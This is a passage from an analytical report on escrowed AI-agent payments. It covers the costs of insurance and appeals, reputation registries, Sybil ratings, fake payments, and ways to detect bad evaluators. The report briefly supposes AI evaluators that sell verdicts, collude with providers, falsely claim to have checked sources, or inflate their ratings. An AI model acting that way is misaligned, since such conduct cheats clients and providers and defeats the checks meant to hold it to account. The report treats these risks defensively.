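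In the researchers' model, the premium is the estimated chance of failure times the amount the collateral doesn't cover, plus a margin. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of failure at 5%, requires 200 USDC of collateral, which leaves 800 USDC uncovered, and adds a 10% margin. The premium is then 0.05 × 800 × 1.1 = 44 USDC. The client would pay more than four times as much for the insurance as for the 10 USDC service.

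Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which an average of 15% of providers' work would fail. When the insurer charged no margin, clients insured 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the insurer ended with a balance of −1,412, even though it estimated every risk perfectly. A 10% margin kept it solvent. When the insurer doubled the premium, clients insured only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. An insurer that charged no margin and missed every sign of risk ended with a balance of −67,483. The loss figures leave out the premiums clients paid, so clients were worse off than the percentages suggest.

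The simulation also assumes that the true outcome becomes known after each job, as it usually does in a currency exchange. Hua and colleagues leave jobs such as reports to ordinary escrow, because the client risks only the fee. If an insurer did cover bad reports, it would need someone to decide whether a report was bad before paying a claim, so a false approval could cost the client both the fee and the compensation.

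### Circle's plan for AI jurors

Circle, which issues USDC, opened its own blockchain, Arc, to the public in September 2026, as Roberts reported in *The corporate blockchain wars are heating up as Circle's Arc goes live* (2026). A month later, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a project to settle disputes over work by AI agents. AI jurors or arbitrators would review the contested work alongside human arbitrators before a decision on payment, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). Allaire also mentioned staking, but didn't present the service as available yet.

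EconoTimes gives no fees, time limits or rules for choosing jurors. The design depends heavily on how the human and AI jurors divide the work. Humans will miss the errors that the models share if they see only the cases on which the AI jurors disagree. Letting either party insist on a human would catch more of those errors, at a higher price.

### What an appeal costs

Suppose an AI evaluator wrongly rejects the bicycle report. The client has named a contract as the official evaluator, and the contract waits three days before acting on the AI's verdict so that the losing side can ask for a jury. A jury has three members, and each charges 50 USDC, the same as the expert review in the earlier example. These fees and times are illustrative.

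If the provider wins the appeal, it receives 94 USDC. It estimates its chance of winning at 70%, so the expected payout is 0.7 × 94 = 65.80 USDC. The jury costs 150 USDC, so the provider doesn't appeal, although it is probably right. If a single expert could decide the appeal for 50 USDC, the provider would appeal, with an expected gain of 15.80 USDC.

In general, an appeal that costs *F* is worthwhile for the provider if

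*p* × 0.94 × *V* > *F*,

where *V* is the price of the job and *p* is the provider's chance of winning. The table gives the lowest price at which this holds, in USDC.

| Review | Cost | 50% chance | 70% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 50 | 106 | 76 | 59 |
| Three jurors | 150 | 319 | 228 | 177 |
| Three jurors, then seven | 500 | 1,064 | 760 | 591 |

Appeals become worthwhile at lower prices when the loser pays. Both sides deposit 150 USDC, the winner gets its deposit back, and a side that doesn't deposit loses by default. The provider now gains 94 USDC if it wins and loses 150 if it doesn't. With a 70% chance of winning, it can expect to gain 20.80 USDC, and the lowest price at which it would appeal falls from 228 to about 68 USDC.

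The client has to weigh the deposit too. Conceding costs it 100 USDC, while fighting and losing costs 250, so it should fight only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. The provider's threshold is about 61%. The deposit discourages hopeless cases, but it also shuts out an honest agent that doesn't have 150 USDC to deposit over a 100 USDC job.

The deadline has to allow time for the evaluation and any appeals. If the evaluator takes one day, each side has three days to contest a decision, and each jury needs seven days, a case with two juries lasts 1 + 3 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 21 days. A client that set the deadline seven days after submission could take its refund while the first jury was still reviewing the case. Leaving 100 USDC idle for three weeks costs only about 0.29 USDC at 5% interest, but a provider that needs its fees to pay for computing may not be able to wait that long.

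### How often people would have to decide

An appeal over objective work doesn't need a human, because the provider can call a program that repeats the check. A disputed market report could go to a second AI evaluator for a dollar or less. The second evaluator might catch a crash or a careless reading by the first, but it would probably repeat an error that comes from how such models generally read reports. A person is needed to correct that kind of error.

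Appeals bring the human arbiter back, but only for contested jobs. If 2% of jobs go to a three-person jury, juries add an average of 3 USDC per job, less than the evaluator's fee. This only works if the evaluator is fairly accurate. Suppose it wrongly rejects 40% of good reports, as Qwen3.5 9B does. If half of all reports are good and every provider with a wrongly rejected report appeals, a fifth of all jobs go to a jury, and the average jury cost rises to 30 USDC per job.

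Some appeals that cost more than the job may still be worth paying for, because they can supply the evidence needed to take a dishonest evaluator's bond. The provider in the example has no reason to spend 150 USDC on such an appeal, so the platform or a common fund would have to pay. Otherwise, a wrong verdict on a 20 USDC job will usually stand. A client or provider with many small jobs can accept these errors as a business expense and switch evaluators if the errors become too frequent.

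Even on an expensive job, a human ruling may not settle whether the verdict was right, because experts often disagree about such work. A jury should recognise a blank page as worthless, or see that the evaluator never opened the file. But if the report's quality is close to the threshold, the result may depend on which jurors the system draws, and if the job is valuable enough, the losing side has a reason to pay for another jury.

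## What public records and reputation show about evaluators

A client choosing an evaluator for the bicycle report wants to know how often that evaluator has been wrong. Every ERC-8183 job leaves a public record, and ERC-8004 adds registries where a client can look up what others say about an agent.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025, according to a guide by Singh (2026). It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It doesn't handle payments.

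The Identity Registry in Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004* gives each agent a number, which is a token the owner can transfer. The token points to a file with the agent's name, its description and the addresses where other agents can reach it. *ERC-8004* acknowledges that the registry can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. Ratings stay with the number when the token is transferred, so the owner of an evaluator with a good record could sell that record to someone who plans to take bribes.

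The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. Each has a number, up to two tags, and an optional link to a file with details. A reviewer can withdraw a rating but can't erase it, and anyone can attach a response.

The rules on who may rate an agent have changed. In the first draft, by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it afterwards. A later draft kept the authorisation and required a score from 0 to 100. The deployed contract has neither rule, and any wallet can now rate an agent, except those of its owner and approved operators (Quicknode, 2026). Requiring authorisation lets an evaluator block ratings from providers whose work it rejected, but without it, strangers can rate an evaluator they have never dealt with.

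The Validation Registry records checks on particular pieces of work. An agent's owner names a validator and publishes a link to the inputs and outputs, along with their hash. The validator responds with a number from 0 to 100 and can link to its evidence. In an escrowed job, the provider could ask the evaluator to record its verdict there, which would tie the verdict to the exact material the evaluator saw.

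ERC-8004's validation registry would be the most useful of the standard's three registries for judging evaluators, but it has barely been deployed. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on the main networks of Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base by 13 May 2026, and Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the other two registries. The standard also leaves any penalty for false validations to the validators' own systems.

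### How a job becomes a rating

Crapis and colleagues recommend turning the outcome of each ERC-8183 job into a signal for ERC-8004. A completed job should count in the provider's favour and may also count in the evaluator's. A rejected job should count as negative or neutral, depending on who rejected it and why. The evaluator should also publish feedback about the provider that can refer to the job and the reason for the verdict.

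The recommendations again reward evaluators for approving work. Suppose 30 of 100 reports are bad. An evaluator that judges them all correctly approves 70 and gets up to 70 good marks. One that also approves 25 of the bad reports gets up to 95. The recommendations don't give evaluators a good mark for a justified refusal or a bad mark for a false approval.

Ratings from the other parties would only partly correct this. A provider will probably praise an evaluator that approved its work and criticise one that rejected it, whether or not the decision was right. The client is better placed to notice a false approval, because it has paid for the report and can read it. But after a false rejection, the client gets its 100 USDC back and may also have a good report, so it has little reason to complain.

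### Why an approved job may hide bad work

The provider's 32-byte reference does not have to be a hash of its file. If it is an order number and the evaluator approves the bicycle job, the file could be a careful report or a blank page. Either way, the job would follow the protocol and leave the same public record.

Sun and colleagues state this as a general result. Let *T* be the record of a settled job, and let *Y* be 1 if the work met the terms and 0 if it didn't. If the protocol allows the same approved record *T* to occur with either value of *Y*, nobody can determine from *T* alone whether the approval was wrong. They call this transcript non-identification.

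The result means that an approval can't make it certain that the work is good, but it can still make it more likely. In the earlier example, half of the submitted reports were bad, but with Qwen3.5 9B's error rates, only about 30% of the approved ones were. Those error rates came from comparing the evaluator's verdicts with human ratings, and the ledger contains no such comparison.

### What the record would need to contain

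If the provider had to record a hash of the report instead of an order number, the record would at least identify the file. Someone would then have to keep the file and the acceptance criteria for a later reviewer.

That is nearly enough for an objective task. Sun and colleagues note that when a proof is tied to the deliverable and a program can check it against the agreed rule, there is no ambiguity about whether the deliverable meets that rule.

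One proposal for subjective work is a common evidence record that links the task, the deliverable's hash, the evaluation procedure, the evidence behind the assessment and the decision. ERC-8183's reason field and hooks could carry such a record, but the draft doesn't define one. For the market report, the record might include the evaluator's instructions, the exact model and settings, the web pages it consulted and its score for each requirement.

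A reviewer could then rerun the parts of the evaluation that always give the same result, and would catch an evaluator that falsely claimed to have opened the provider's sources. But if the evaluator relied on a web page with false sales figures, a rerun with the saved page would produce the same wrong verdict. To catch this error, someone would still have to read the report and disagree with the verdict, and the record would need to include that second opinion.

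Keeping so much evidence also conflicts with confidentiality. The client could store an encrypted copy and give the key only to a reviewer, but then the public would have to trust the reviewer's word.

### What the existing feedback contains

In practice, the feedback on ERC-8004 contains much less. Sun and colleagues looked at the first 10,000 identities on Ethereum and found 980 ratings of 628 agents. One address wrote 645 of those ratings. The researchers could retrieve the linked file for 223 ratings and read 219 of the files. Those 219 came from 178 reviewers but covered only 12 agents.

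None of the 219 files named a job or task in the fields the researchers searched. Four concerned checks of whether an agent's server was responding. Two led to confirmed USDC payments to one agent's wallet, but neither contained a hash of the work, and one named the wrong blockchain. In 198 cases, the file matched the hash on the ledger, which shows that nobody had changed the file since the reviewer recorded its hash, but not that its claims were true.

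Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows one of the earliest ratings on Ethereum, a score of 80 that an agent received on 30 January. The comment reads: "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." It mentions no job, payment or deliverable.

The registry doesn't check whether a rating's links to a job and a payment are consistent. In a local test, Sun and colleagues submitted one rating with consistent links and seven with missing or contradictory ones, and the registry accepted all eight. A separate program that compared the links accepted only the consistent rating, so a marketplace could do this checking itself.

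Early Ethereum identities may not be representative. According to a reply in the discussion *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, high transaction costs hide much of the activity on Ethereum, and agents on Base leave far more feedback. But the ratings on Base are no better supported. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the registries' launch until 13 May 2026, and downloaded the linked files.

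| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Because reviewers could have paid for a service without attaching the receipt, the researchers checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent the type of USDC transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and the other 93.8% wrote 94.9% of the ratings. Some of them could have paid another way, but most were probably not customers.

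The numbers are hard to compare. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers apparently scored out of 5 and others out of 100, so an average of 4 could be good or very bad. Other reviewers used the field for revenue, with values up to nearly 5,000. The standard deliberately lets developers record whatever they want to measure, so clients have no single score for comparing two evaluators.

### Buying a reputation

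An evaluator can buy ratings for much less than a provider would pay for a false approval. The registry's own summary is a plain average, and the contract accepts values up to 10³⁸ in either direction. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *τ*. An evaluator with 50 honest ratings averaging 60 could reach 95 with a single rating of 1,845. A competitor could use the same method to bring it down to zero.

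Capping ratings at 100 makes the manipulation more laborious but hardly more expensive. It then takes *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*) perfect ratings, which is 350 in this example and would cost about 95 cents at the median cost on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the typical agent needed only one perfect rating to reach an average of 90, because most agents had few ratings.

The same study looked for fake reviewers by tracing who first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. It flagged reviewers whose wallets led back to a common source as probable Sybil identities. These reviewers made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without their ratings, 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would have no ratings.

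Accounts with the same funder may be controlled by different people, so the percentages could be too high. A wallet service may fund thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and Demsys funded both outside evaluators in its ERC-8183 test. However, the largest groups also behaved like automated campaigns, rating one agent after another with the same scores and tags. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent up to 1,181 times.

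Fake ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised its average by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. An evaluator with a poor score may have been attacked, or may have received automated ratings that somebody set at 70.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median and limiting how much each reviewer or group of linked reviewers can contribute. A median resists manipulation only while fewer than half of the ratings are fake, so it would fail by itself on Base, where flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the ratings. A client would do better to use the registry's summary function to count only ratings from reviewers it already trusts. The most informative reviewers of an evaluator would be clients that have paid someone to recheck its verdicts.

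More recent data show similar concentration. By October 2026, ASPERN's *Counterparty check*, a service that tracks agents' payments and ratings, had read 681,217 ratings, and ten addresses had written 44% of them. Of the 50,920 rated agents, 33,030 had only one reviewer.

### Payments that prove little

Payments can be fake, so requiring proof of payment with each rating, as Xiong and colleagues recommend, may not stop strangers from inventing reviews. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual funding source or a distinctive address pattern, then checked whether each payment went to a wallet outside the payer's group.

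| | Share of payments |
|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money stayed in a closed loop | 21.2% |
| Internal: both wallets belonged to the same linked group | 63.8% |
| Unattributed: the payment reached a wallet outside any known group of the payer's | 15.0% |

The fictitious payments accounted for 54% of the value. Internal payments may be innocent, for example if one company manages wallets for many users, so Ling and colleagues don't call them fake. They argue only that such payments can't count as evidence of independent customers. They traced $187,861 to services they could name and set the upper limit for genuine payments at $20.3 million, so the genuine total could be anywhere between the two.

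Fake payments are common partly because they are cheap. Intermediaries called facilitators submit x402 payments to the blockchain and cover the transaction fees, which came to about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Someone who wants ratings backed by receipts can therefore send a cent to a second wallet of their own and attach the proof of payment, without losing the cent.

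A completed escrow job is only slightly harder to fake. Suppose one owner controls the client, the provider and the evaluator, and runs a job for 1 USDC. With the 1% platform fee and 5% evaluator fee used earlier, the owner gets back 0.99 USDC. For 10 USDC plus transaction fees, the owner could give the evaluator a record of a thousand completed jobs. A client checking that record should pay more attention to who the other parties were than to the number of jobs.

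### How much escrowed work exists

The x402 totals are also weak evidence about escrow, because most x402 buyers pay before they receive anything. For escrowed work, ASPERN counted 411,801 jobs between agents on Base by October 2026 and $1.0 million settled between agents overall. If both figures cover the same activity, the average job was worth about $2.40, far less than the 100 USDC report. At that price, hardly any provider would pay for a human to review a rejection.

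Outside Base, the same service had counted 29,343 escrows between agents on the Cardano blockchain since June 2025. ERC-8183 is newer. In the discussion thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft, one participant called a newcomer's system the "first production ERC-8183 deployment we're aware of".

A platform such as Virtuals could publish much larger totals for the same activity without misstating anything. In the currency-exchange example, the client pays a fee of 10 USDC and hands over 1,000 USDC to be exchanged, which might be counted as 10 USDC of commerce or as 1,010. A platform might also include refunded jobs, jobs on other blockchains or jobs between its own test agents. Transaction counts vary too, because some systems record more events than others for one piece of work. ASPERN's *Where agents are being paid* therefore compares networks by the number of participants and leaves out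 registrations.

Independent counts also differ. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 ERC-8004 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks as of 3 August 2026, with 79% of the ratings on Base. It reports 11,705 ratings on BNB Smart Chain, but Xiong and colleagues had counted 29,444 there in May. Reviewers can't delete ratings, so the total should not have fallen. Jin and colleagues used totals from a public interface, which may omit some records, whereas Xiong and colleagues read the blockchain directly.

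None of these totals shows how many jobs had an independent evaluator. For ERC-8183 jobs, a researcher could calculate an upper limit by excluding jobs in which the client's own address is the evaluator, since each job's first event lists the client, the provider and the evaluator. The true number could be lower because an owner can use a different address for each role. On the Virtuals network, the researcher would also have to exclude jobs without any evaluation.

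The studies of ratings and payments described here don't document an evaluator selling a verdict either. A participant in the thread on Crapis and colleagues' draft pointed out that a provider and an evaluator could collude, but nobody there reported losing money to such an attack. Xiong and colleagues leave open whether manipulated ratings have caused any losses.

### Can unusual approval rates expose a bad evaluator?

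Anyone can calculate an evaluator's approval rate from the ledger, so a marketplace might try to find bad evaluators by looking for unusual rates. The trouble is that this rate depends on the work as well as the evaluator. Let *b* be the share of submissions that are bad, *α* the evaluator's false approval rate and *β* its false rejection rate. It then approves

*A* = *bα* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *β*)

of all submissions. The ledger shows *A* but none of the other three quantities.

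An accurate evaluator and an inaccurate one can therefore have the same approval rate. If 20% of submissions are bad and an evaluator judges every one correctly, it approves 80%. An evaluator also approves 80% if half of its submissions are bad and it approves 65% of the bad ones and rejects 5% of the good ones. An unusual approval rate can also have an innocent explanation. For example, an evaluator whose clients hire only excellent providers should approve almost everything.

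Assigning jobs at random removes some of this ambiguity, because all evaluators face a similar mix of work. If one approves 90% of jobs and another 60% over hundreds of jobs, their standards must differ. The rates still don't show whether the first is too lenient or the second too harsh.

Smaller differences between evaluators are very hard to detect from approval rates. Suppose a tenth of submissions are bad and two evaluators approve all the good ones. The first also approves 5% of the bad submissions and the second 10%, so their overall approval rates are 90.5% and 91%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a marketplace would need about 42,000 jobs from each evaluator. All the jobs ASPERN counted on Base would be enough for fewer than ten evaluators.

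Far fewer jobs are needed if someone knows which reports were bad. The table shows the results when a marketplace flags any evaluator that approves more than a set number of bad reports. Each limit keeps the chance of wrongly flagging the 5% evaluator below one in twenty.

| Bad reports judged | Flag if it approves at least | Chance of flagging an evaluator with a 5% false approval rate | Chance of flagging one with a 10% rate |
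|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 | 3% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 | 4% | 86% |

So it takes roughly 200 bad reports to tell the two evaluators apart with reasonable confidence. That means about 2,000 jobs if a tenth of submissions are bad, or about 400 if half are.

To calculate an evaluator's false approval rate, somebody must first find out which reports were bad, among both those it approved and those it rejected, because the rate is the share of bad reports that it approved. At 50 USDC per expert review, checking 2,000 jobs would cost 100,000 USDC.

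Planted jobs are much cheaper. A marketplace could submit 200 reports that it knows to be bad, using its own client and provider addresses. An evaluator that approves 10% of bad reports would approve about 20. At 100 USDC per job, the marketplace would lose only the 6 USDC in fees on each approval, or about 120 USDC, plus the cost of writing the reports, because the rest of each payment would go to its own address. The test measures how well the evaluator judges that kind of bad report.

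An evaluator's approval rate for a particular provider can hint at bribery, which planted jobs don't catch. Suppose an evaluator approves 60% of all reports but has approved all 20 from one provider. If that provider's work were no better than average, this would happen by chance about once in 27,000 times. The provider may simply be good, so the marketplace should check how often other evaluators approve its work. If they reject half of it, the 20 reports are worth rereading. But an evaluator that sold one verdict to each of 20 providers would leave no such pattern, and it could keep its overall rate normal by rejecting 20 good reports from others.
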